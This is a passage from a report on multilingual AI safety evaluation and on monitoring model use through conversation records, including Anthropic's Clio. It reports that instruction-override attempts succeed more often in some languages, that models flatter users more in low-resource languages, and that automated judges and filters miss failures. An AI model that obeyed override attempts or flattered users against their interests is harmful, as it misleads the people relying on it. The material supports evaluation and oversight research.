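Government testers have also found fairly small gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led with official bodies from Japan, Kenya, France and five other jurisdictions. The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and other crime, along with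 attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. An automated judge marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people fluent in the language checked the marks.

Human raters judged 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's to be acceptable, and every language scored within about 10–15% of English. English scored worse than some of the other languages on privacy.

These averages hide weak spots. For one model, attempts to override its instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. Some acceptable answers were also not useful. One model replied to half of the Cantonese prompts in English and to another 42% in Mandarin, and some French answers passed only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. The teams relied on a single run for most languages, and the Japanese team says the exercise took place before February 2025, so the percentages are a poor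 guide to current models. The teams' findings about automated judges are of more lasting use.

### Failures that automated judges miss

Developers rely on automated judges because human reviewers are slow and, in many languages, hard to find. Vij and colleagues measured how often their judge disagreed with the human reviewers.

| Language | Judge and reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
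| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The French team agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and differed more often on whether it counted as a refusal. Elsewhere the most common cause was more serious: a model would begin with a warning, then give the harmful information anyway, and the judge would pass the answer because of the warning. The judge could also miss a bad detail in an otherwise sensible answer. When asked in English about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, a model advised the user to keep away and call the authorities. In Farsi it recommended talking to the neighbour, and the judge accepted this.

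The Japanese team published enough detail to work out how many failures the judge caught. For each model, people and the judge marked the same 400 answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Share of failures caught | 51% | 37% |
| Failure rate according to people | 20% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 10% | 3% |

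The share of failures caught is *s* in the earlier calculation about reading samples of conversations. A developer who trusted this judge would have thought the models were two or three times safer in Japanese than the reviewers found.

For Model 2, the judge and the reviewers disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 19 of 400 cases, or under 5%, yet the judge missed almost two-thirds of the failures. The disagreement rate was low because most answers were acceptable, and those are easy to agree on. The low disagreement in Kiswahili and Malay therefore does not establish that the judge caught the failures in those languages.

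The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted among these 800, which the Japanese team considered promising for its use as a screening tool. But missed failures matter most in screening, because nobody reads the answers that pass. The reviewers could also see the judge's marks while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the true share of failures caught could be even lower.

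A judge that works better in English than in other languages can also hide a real difference in a model's safety between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 20% in Telugu, and the judge catches 95% of the English failures and half of the Telugu ones. The measured failure rates will be 9.5% and 10%, and the developer will conclude that the safeguards work about equally well in both languages. This kind of error is quite likely because the judge is itself a language model, so a shortage of Telugu training text can weaken it in the same language as the model it grades.

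Better models may not remove the problem. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested in eleven languages five openly available moderation systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent language models. The test paired harmful messages with harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if testers count only false alarms, which is a good reason to be cautious about the Japanese result.

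Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one person marked all the Farsi answers. A developer can measure that kind of error by giving the same answers to several people, but it cannot measure the judge's error without someone who reads the language.

### Models that were least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that safeguards do not weaken consistently as languages have less text, which makes it harder for a developer to predict where they will fail. They tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at several settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each, and collected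 1.9 million responses.

A raw failure rate mixes up several things, since a model may do badly in Swahili because the model is weak, because Swahili is hard for all models or because somebody translated the prompts badly. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from school examinations, where the chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

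P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

- θ_j is how safe the configuration is in general, with English as the baseline.
- δ_jL is how much safer that configuration is in language *L* than in English. It is negative if the configuration is less safe there.
- β_i is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty of the language for every configuration and prompt.
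- τ_iL is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language after the other terms have had their effect.
- α_i is how sharply the prompt separates safe configurations from unsafe ones.
- σ turns the result into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a result of zero means 50%.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a configuration has θ = 3 and a prompt has β = 1 and α = 1. The probability of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.5 and γ is 0.5 in another language, the probability drops to σ(1), or 73%. If this particular prompt also has a τ of 1, the probability drops to σ(0), or 50%. The developer can now see that the 38-point drop has more than one cause. A low δ is a reason to retrain the model, but a high τ is a reason to read the prompt first, because the translation may be wrong.

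The data alone don't determine how to divide the difficulty between γ and τ, because adding one point to γ and subtracting one point from every τ would leave all the probabilities the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike in all the languages, required their τ to stay near zero, and assumed that most other values of τ are small. These choices affect the estimates of γ and τ but not the raw failure rates.

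Measured by raw failure rate, 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 Grok, all four DeepSeek and two of the five Claude configurations. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Incomprehension alone does not explain Grok's refusals in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found it in about 2% of Grok's responses, too few to account for the gap. The pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts, in 22 of 53 configurations, though partly in different models. Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation, but one possibility they raise is that developers balance helpfulness and caution differently.

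The number 22 is less general than it sounds because most of it comes from Grok models at different settings, and DeepSeek's failure rate was only about 3% overall. The comparison also depends on an automated judge. Human reviewers checked 30 answers per language and agreed with the judge on 93–97% of them. Among the non-English answers, however, native speakers read only those in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and reviewers used machine translation for the rest, including Swahili and Javanese. Even so, the Bengali result is evidence against the claim that safeguards always weaken outside English. Developers have to test each model in each language because another company's results may be misleading.

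Testers also have to try each prompt more than once, because models switched between safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages than in English. If a prompt produces an unsafe response three times in ten, a single attempt will miss the failure 70% of the time, while ten attempts will miss it about 3% of the time.

Results from other languages can help developers predict a model's safety in a language they cannot test. Zhang and colleagues left one language out of the data to see how well their formula could predict outcomes in it. Given one safe and one unsafe outcome in that language, the formula assigned the higher probability to the safe one about 87% of the time. Much of what makes a prompt hard or a model unsafe therefore carries over between languages, but each prompt's τ does not, and a failure specific to one language would appear in τ.

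### Flattery in 38 languages

Most multilingual tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Flattery is a different kind of misbehaviour, in which a model agrees with users whether or not they are right. Users have little reason to complain when a model agrees with them, so developers probably need to test for flattery.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The researchers used machine translation to produce the same prompts in 38 languages, and two volunteers per language checked the translations. Each prompt came with two ready-made replies, one that endorsed the user's opinion and one that refused or disagreed. The researchers calculated each reply's probability under the model, averaged over its tokens, and counted flattery when the agreeing reply was more probable.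 They grouped the languages into 19 with plenty of text, 14 with less, including Hindi and Tamil, and five that developers rarely include in alignment training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

| Model | Plenty of text | Less text | Hardly any training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
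| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

All six models preferred the flattering reply more often in the languages they had hardly been trained on. The increase was about as large for dangerous subjects, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones, such as entertainment.

It is less clear that the models' agreement was flattery. A model with no ability in Khmer would pick the agreeing reply half the time if the two replies were otherwise equally likely. Agreement rates of 45–57% could therefore mean that the model no longer favored disagreeing and was choosing almost at random. Several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous subjects in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain as random choice. The test also measured how models choose between fixed replies, which may differ from how they write their own. The models were small,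 though they are the kind that people can run on cheap local hardware.

The rows for Gemma and Sarvam-M are the most informative. According to Shah and colleagues, their developers had worked specifically on some of the languages in the middle column, and there the penalty nearly or entirely disappeared. It returned in Khmer and Lao. This fits the evidence in the opening section that safety training improved models in the languages developers targeted, but not reliably in others.

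### What the test sets contain

A developer can truthfully say it tested a model in Hausa even if it used very few Hausa questions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) checks for this problem in 20 datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French, most of them for training or testing safeguards. It judges each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset can be excellent in French and poor in Hausa.

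One team produced Swahili and Hausa material using the same translation software and checks, which makes the two languages especially useful to compare. The team set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93 and its Hausa ones 66, and it released the Hausa documents anyway. Hausa conversations from the same project scored 93, so the language alone does not explain the low score. In each language, one native speaker had checked 20 samples. Someone who read only that the dataset covered ten African languages would not have known that the Hausa documents fell below the team's own minimum.

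Onuoha and colleagues also found that the public version of one dataset contained 300 Hausa items, although its paper described 986. They found that four Swahili datasets included the same collection of tweets under different labels, so a model that passed two of those tests had not passed two independent tests. In one Hausa test, an automated judge agreed with people only 69% of the time.

The most worrying gap is in material on self-harm. The audit found none in Hausa, and none in Swahili that was originally written by native speakers. Jacaranda's pilot for mothers in Kano State uses Hausa, so anyone checking how a model responds to a suicidal mother there would have found nothing in these datasets to start from.

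The gaps did not follow wealth exactly. Swahili had misinformation data written by native speakers, because of interest in a particular election, while French had none. The audit covers only three languages, and one person assessed each dataset in each language, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

Even a widely used test can contain mistakes that only a native speaker would notice. Native speakers who read 945 of Zhang and colleagues' translated prompts found problems in 11% of them, though the dataset's creators had described its translations as native. One translation had turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, so a model that answers it helpfully is marked as failing even though the answer is harmless. Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it badly distorts a few results but doesn't explain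 the general pattern.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to recognise the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. The first problem may take a lot more Swahili text to fix, while the second may need only a modest adjustment.

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models' weak understanding of low-resource languages blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this on three small open-weight models in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. They seldom refused harmless requests in either group, so their refusals had not simply become erratic.

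Aziz and colleagues then looked inside the models. At any stage of processing, a model represents a prompt *x* as a long list of numbers, h(x). They averaged these lists over harmful prompts (μ_harmful) and over harmless ones (μ_harmless), using only high-resource languages, and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / length of (μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

score of x = h(x) · v

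A high score means the model represents the prompt much as it represents harmful prompts in English, French or Chinese. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models normally refuse. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often detect harmful prompts without refusing them.

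*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to contradict this. The paper measured the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English difference each language retained. It was less than 10% in nearly every case, and the main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

Both results can be true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmful prompts in English score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. In Hausa the averages are 1 and 0, so only 10% of the difference remains. If individual Hausa scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a harmful prompt will still score higher than a harmless one 99% of the time. The scores separate the two almost perfectly, but the model refuses neither because both score well below 5.

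This does not reconcile all the results. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports a slightly negative figure for Amharic in Llama, meaning that harmful prompts shifted in the wrong direction. The two teams' figures are not strictly comparable, because they measured at different points inside the models and one team used ten languages to define the direction while the other used only English.

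The evidence so far suggests that failure to act explains a good part of the gap in these small models, and weak recognition probably explains some of the rest. Making the same measurements on Claude or GPT would require access to their internal workings. If the same is true of them, developers will find it harder to cite cost as a reason for leaving low-resource languages unprotected.

### What the industry recommends

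Developers already know about most of these problems. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). According to the Forum, safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

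The Forum cites the Singapore-led exercise and recommends that developers check an automated judge separately in each language before relying on it. It also wants them to publish results for each language instead of a single score, and to test the model separately from the finished product, because problems may come from either the model's training or a filter added later. For high-risk subjects, it recommends reviewers who are both native speakers and experts in the field, though it acknowledges they are scarce.

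Because nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, the Forum suggests that developers may need to sort them into tiers. A few would get full testing, others basic testing, and low-resource languages a minimum level of safety and some research. The criteria for the top tier include the number of speakers, the amount of text available and the presence of people who might misuse the model. These criteria make sense for biological weapons, which could harm people anywhere. If developers used the same criteria to test for ordinary mistakes, Kazakh would get a low priority because it has fairly few speakers and little text, even though a wrong dose is as dangerous for a Kazakh child as for any other.

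These are recommendations, and the Forum does not disclose how closely any member follows them. But like the voluntary commitments from New Delhi, they make it hard for developers to say they don't know about the general problem, which now includes automated judges that are unreliable in languages such as Japanese and Telugu.

### What translation leaves out

Translated tests are useful for comparison because the same prompt in ten languages shows where a model behaves differently. But they carry the assumptions of the place where they were written. The joint exercise included a prompt meant to test whether models respect the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the supposed violation was legal there. The Farsi team noted that the translated prompts were in formal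 Farsi, while people may well write to a chatbot in a substantially different informal style.

Even corrected prompts miss harms that have no English counterpart. One way to find these is to ask local people. The Forum describes a challenge organised by a Singapore government agency in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in regional languages and elicited over 1,000 of them.

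The missing question about the syrup would be even harder to detect. Most of the tests in this section use requests that a model should refuse or opinions it should not endorse, while the parent in Kazakhstan asked an innocent question and got a plausible answer. If a developer translates a set of medical questions into Kazakh, the reference answers will still assume the syrup the test writers had in mind, much as a camera test might use only green circuit boards. The judge will then mark "7.5 millilitres" correct because it matches the answer key.

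A better translation of the test question would not help, because the original does not contain the relevant fact. A pharmacist in Almaty could probably write a suitable question in a few minutes, but the developer would have to consult one before releasing the model, and again when the pharmacies change their stock.

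## What developers can see in records of use

Once a model is in use, its developer no longer has to guess what people in Almaty will ask, because questions sent through the developer's own app go to its servers. The developer also needs to be able to read them. Facebook had the posts from Myanmar on its servers, but too few people who could read them. AI developers can use their own models to read most of what people send, which Facebook could not do then.

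### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them. It works in six steps:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a small Claude model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is in English, runs to two sentences at most and leaves out names, places and all other proper nouns.
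2. A second program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm then sorts the lists into groups, putting each one in the group whose average it most resembles.
3. A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from inside each group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and description that fit only the first set.
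4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A Claude model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
6. Claude arranges the groups in levels, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

The analyst sees descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, a developer could process all 2 million monthly conversations in the imaginary language L for about $1,000, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave a language out. People would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 of those conversations.

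To test how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing.

| Language | Assigned to the right subject |
|---|---|
| English | 95.4% |
| Spanish | 95.0% |
| Japanese | 94.4% |
| Hindi | 94.1% |
| Arabic | 93.9% |
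| Turkish | 93.5% |
| Georgian | 92.7% |

Georgian had the lowest score of the 15 languages. Clio made about 60% more mistakes in Georgian than in English, but it still got more than nine in ten right, far better than an English-speaking reviewer could do unaided.

The test was probably easier than real use. Claude wrote the conversations it was tested on, while real users misspell words, use slang and mix languages. The 15 languages included Armenian and Afrikaans but not Kazakh, Hausa or Burmese. Accuracy also dropped to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects, though Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing good examples.

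More importantly, the test measured only whether Clio could identify the subject of a conversation. Recognising that a Kazakh conversation is about a child's fever is much easier than recognising that the dose in it is wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing these accuracy figures for questions about how the model behaved, because the original study did not cover such questions.

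### What it revealed about safety filters

Clio has found failures that nobody reported. Tamkin and colleagues used it to look for errors in the automatic filters that Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. They took 500,000 conversations from late 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was on a scale of 1 to 5. Then they compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the filters had flagged. The two measures mostly rose and fell together (correlation 0.71), so the groups where they diverged were the ones to investigate.

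The filters flagged too much in some groups. They often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and harmless programming questions that touched on security. They also flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged too little in other groups, catching 60% of conversations in a group asking for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules also prohibited.

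A job seeker might never learn that a filter had flagged their CV, and someone who got a forbidden translation would have no reason to complain. In these cases the developer found the failure without needing the user to notice or report it.

The method depends on the filter and Claude making different mistakes. If both perform poorly in Hausa, they may miss the same harmful conversation, and no disagreement will appear. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones on 200 conversations and found strong agreement, but they do not report the result by language. The rating is also based on how dangerous a conversation looks, so a polite question about a feverish child, answered with a plausible but wrong dose, would probably get the lowest score.

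### What companies look for

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and uses it for much more than filters. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002%, or one in 50,000, broke the company's rules on elections. These figures are so precise because someone decided in advance what to look for. The tool could produce similar figures for an election in Kenya if someone wrote the questions and enough Kenyans used Claude.

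In spring 2026 Anthropic also let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received descriptions and counts of groups of conversations, and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

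The pilot showed that the method can easily mislead. Results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and a badly worded question is hard to detect because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford study because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. According to the appendix, Claude's descriptions tend to exaggerate, so a model that merely agreed with a user may appear under "uncritical sycophancy". Claude will also find a fault in every conversation if the question assumes there is one, so a developer who asked what went wrong in its Kazakh conversations would get a long list of problems whether or not the model had done badly.

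Other companies have published such work less regularly. Tamkin and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, one of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and one of 10,000 with ChatGPT. The OpenAI figures on Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese show where ChatGPT is growing, which helps a company decide where to look, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong.

### Whose conversations are in the records

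A developer learns most from the people who use its product most. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, located a million conversations from the Claude app by country and calculated

usage index = country's share of Claude conversations / country's share of working-age population

An index of 1 means that people in a country use Claude as much as its population would suggest.

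| Country | Share of conversations, August 2025 | Usage index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% | 3.62 |
| India | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.86 |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 3.73 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 2.67 |
| Indonesia | 1.9% | 0.36 |
| Israel | 1.1% | 7.00 |
| Nigeria | 0.7% | 0.20 |

Americans had about 18 times as many conversations with Claude per working-age person as Nigerians. Twenty-five places, including Tonga, Samoa and Palau, did not appear in the million conversations. A failure that affects the same share of conversations everywhere will therefore produce far more examples from rich countries.

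The pattern had not changed much three months later, in data from November 2025. Anthropic (2026) found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling further ahead. India remained second with 5.8% of use. The latest edition, from June 2026, focuses on when people use Claude, what they produce with it and what they expect from AI.

People who use Claude in poorer countries now may also differ from those who will use it later. Programming made up more than half of Claude use in India in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. Anthropic found that coursework was most common in the lowest-income countries, and suggested that early users there tend to be technical people or students. A developer studying Claude's Indian records will learn more about software engineers than about parents with a sick child, much as Stewart's Western designer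 would have heard mainly from people in Accra who lived like Londoners.

The country labels can also be unreliable. A proxy or virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the user appears to be where that computer is. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, a critique published in January 2026, points to the Seychelles, whose index in the November data was many times that of any comparable country, plausibly because of such traffic. In August, Appel and colleagues had put the Seychelles in their lower-middle tier, with an index of no more than 0.85, and a small island country is unlikely to have changed its habits that much in three months.

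A few conversations assigned to the wrong country hardly affect a total as large as India's. In a small market such as Seychelles, they could outnumber the real ones, and a developer studying "Seychellois" users might be studying people from elsewhere. Those people's own countries would seem to have fewer users than they do. Checking the language of each conversation would expose some of these errors, but not when the actual and recorded countries share a language.

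The same critique disputes how much income explains. Appel and colleagues found that a 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.7% more use. When the critique excluded the Seychelles and looked only at middle-income countries, the figure fell to 0.44%, and income explained only 17% of the differences between them. Some of that loss of explanatory power is expected because incomes vary less within a band than across the world, but this doesn't explain the smaller slope, so language, internet access or the popularity of rival chatbots may also matter. The critique also points out that people in a country with little Claude use may prefer ChatGPT. The index therefore shows fairly well which markets Anthropic hears little from, but it does not measure how much AI people there use.

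### How privacy rules can remove a small market

Clio drops small groups because a description that fits only a few people might reveal who they are. This safeguard can also hide the markets a developer knows least about.

Let *m* be the smallest number of conversations that a group may contain, and *r* the share of a market's conversations that concern the group's subject. The developer then needs at least *m*/*r* conversations from that market for the group to be kept. In a hypothetical example, if *m* is 100 and 1% of conversations are about doses of medicine, the developer needs at least 10,000 conversations.

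A worldwide sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only 2,500 in language L, about 25 of them on doses, so the group would fall below the minimum and not appear. But L has 2 million conversations a month, so a developer that samples L separately can collect the 10,000 conversations from a few hours of traffic. In a market with 5,000 conversations a month, this would take two months. If the minimum rose to 1,000, it would take a day and a half for L and 20 months for the smaller market, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

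According to the appendix, Anthropic merges some of Clio's small groups into larger ones instead of deleting them. A group of Kazakh conversations about doses might end up in a general group about children's health, where its particular problem would be hard to see.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies. Before Anthropic published the group descriptions from the 2026 pilot, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from them and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source software project, because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Higher minimums should prevent that, but they would also make small markets harder to study.

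Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, it switches off both the size minimums and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic can therefore examine even a very small market this way. The published accounts of these searches cover misuse by users, such as producing spam or reselling access to Claude, rather than ways Claude failed users.

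### Traffic that the developer cannot study

The records also depend on how people reach the model.

| Route to the model | What the developer can study |
|---|---|
| Individual accounts in the Claude app | Conversations, with language and country |
| Team and Enterprise accounts | Left out of Clio's published results and the 2026 pilot |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Tasks, in some studies, but not the country; part of the traffic for misuse |
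| Customers with zero-retention agreements | Left out of Clio altogether |
| Claude through Amazon's cloud | Amazon does not share prompts or answers |
| Open-weight models that others run | Nothing, unless the deployer sends it |

This leaves out many of the settings where a wrong answer could do the most damage, since hospitals, banks and governments have good reasons to insist on privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a partial solution developed with more than 100 customers in healthcare and other industries. The customer keeps the data in cloud storage it controls, and the system checks for misuse without Anthropic holding the records. Its stated purpose is to catch problems such as fraud, cyberattacks and stolen passwords. A hospital could use the same arrangement to look for bad medical advice, but somebody would have to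 design that check separately.

Anthropic (2026) notes that people increasingly give Claude long tasks to carry out by itself, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how they use it. For example, if a clinic's software uses Claude to sort a thousand patient messages overnight, the record may contain no reaction from anyone.

Use is hardest to track for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can count downloads from its own site, but one download may serve thousands of patients or go unused, and people can copy the files without visiting the site again. Developers therefore cannot tell from their own records how widely people in low-income countries use these models. For example, none of the messages in Jacaranda's Kano State pilot has to pass through Meta.

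Correction is harder for the same reason. A developer that runs its own model can replace a bad version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and often doesn't know who has them, so it cannot warn them directly. A public announcement will reach deployers who follow the developer's news, but it may miss a small clinic whose chatbot a contractor set up two years ago.

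In many of these cases, the deployer still has the records on its own computers. The Clio paper includes the system's main instructions and names the openly available program that turns summaries into numbers, so an organisation like Jacaranda could build something similar. It would have fewer conversations than Anthropic but would know much more about each one, such as which clinic the mother attends. The developer would benefit only if the deployer shared its findings.

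### Can models close the gap by reading their own records?

Where the developer has the records, there is a strong case that AI can remove much of the old feedback problem. A model can read conversations in Burmese, Georgian and Kazakh in one afternoon, for a twentieth of a cent each. Nobody has to complain, find the right form or persuade a helpdesk to pass the complaint on. Because the tool groups similar conversations, it can bring together seven failures that different employees would each have dismissed.

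In the paracetamol case, the parent never typed the strength of the syrup, so another model reading the record in Kazakh would probably accept the dose. If the parent had mentioned a local brand, Clio's rule against proper nouns would have removed the name from the summary.

But the record does show that the model failed to ask for the strength. The developer had already trained it to ask in English, so someone there could write a question for the tool, such as "Did the model ask how strong the medicine was before giving a dose?" If the answer is yes in 95% of English conversations and 10% of Kazakh ones, the developer has found the failure without knowing anything about Kazakh pharmacies. Anthropic Insights can already tally answers to multiple-choice questions like this. Someone who reads Kazakh should check a sample before the developer relies on the tally, since nobody has published the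 tool's accuracy on such judgements.

Using AI to read records therefore works well when the developer already has a rule that the model follows in one language but not in another, and much less well when nobody has thought of the rule. If the English training had also ignored the strength of the syrup, the model would behave the same way in every language, and a comparison between languages would find no difference.

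Users sometimes supply the missing information. A programmer runs code Claude wrote, sees an error and pastes it into the chat a minute later for Claude to fix, so the record contains both the faulty code and the error message. A parent who gives a child too much medicine after a wrong answer from Claude has no such reason to return to the chat. Developers can therefore learn more from records about failures in programming than in medicine, where harm appears later and outside the conversation.

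Users' annoyance is a poor indicator of harm. In the Oxford group's early results from the 2026 pilot, reported by Anthropic, users pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed with them and seemed satisfied when it helped. A developer who searched for unhappy users would find many refusals, some of them correct. The parent who received a confident answer about a dose would be among the satisfied users, like the owners of the Indian stoves.

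Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyses conversations but not what people do afterwards, is of little use for finding rare events, and cannot prove that a problem is absent. They recommend combining it with surveys and studies of real-world effects, and Anthropic has since done some of this.

In one of these efforts, an AI interviewer spoke with people in 159 countries and 70 languages in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Interviews can reveal outcomes that could not appear in the original conversation. An American freelancer, for example, said that Claude had helped correct a misdiagnosis that had lasted more than nine years. Interviews could in principle also reveal a wrong dose, if the parent had connected it with the child's illness.

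Anthropic also linked a survey to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents, noting that "usage data only carries so much information". It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which made the results more reliable but excluded people who had tried Claude a few times and given up. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) found that, among about 2,000 users, wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI, which a count of conversations would not show, than to how much they used Claude.

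These studies fill part of the gap, but all three drew on people who already used Claude. The customers Hirschman described, who leave without complaining, are as hard to find in a survey of current users as in the records. Users also don't always know what happened to them, and in those cases somebody has to measure the outcome independently, as Hanna and colleagues did with carbon monoxide.

### The privacy objection

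To find failures in small markets, developers would have to examine those conversations more closely, and there are good reasons to object, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the raw conversations they checked contained information that could identify a person or a small group. They also acknowledge that a summary can expose a community without naming anyone in it. Their privacy scale accepts a description that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. That may be adequate for users in a large city, but such a description could still identify a persecuted minority of a few thousand people who share a language.

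Anthropic replies that the protections work. In a check of 5,000 conversations, the share with identifying information fell from 10% to about 1.5% after Claude summarised them, and to zero in the group descriptions that analysts see. The Imperial College team failed to identify anybody, which is more persuasive evidence because outsiders did the work. The appendix also argues that sharing no data at all would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind".

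This addresses worries about published results better than worries about the company itself. The Imperial College team tested what Anthropic releases. Their threat model explicitly excludes how the company generally handles user data, uses the tool internally and secures its systems. Well-anonymised summaries don't reassure someone who fears that a government will demand the raw conversations or that an employee will misuse them.

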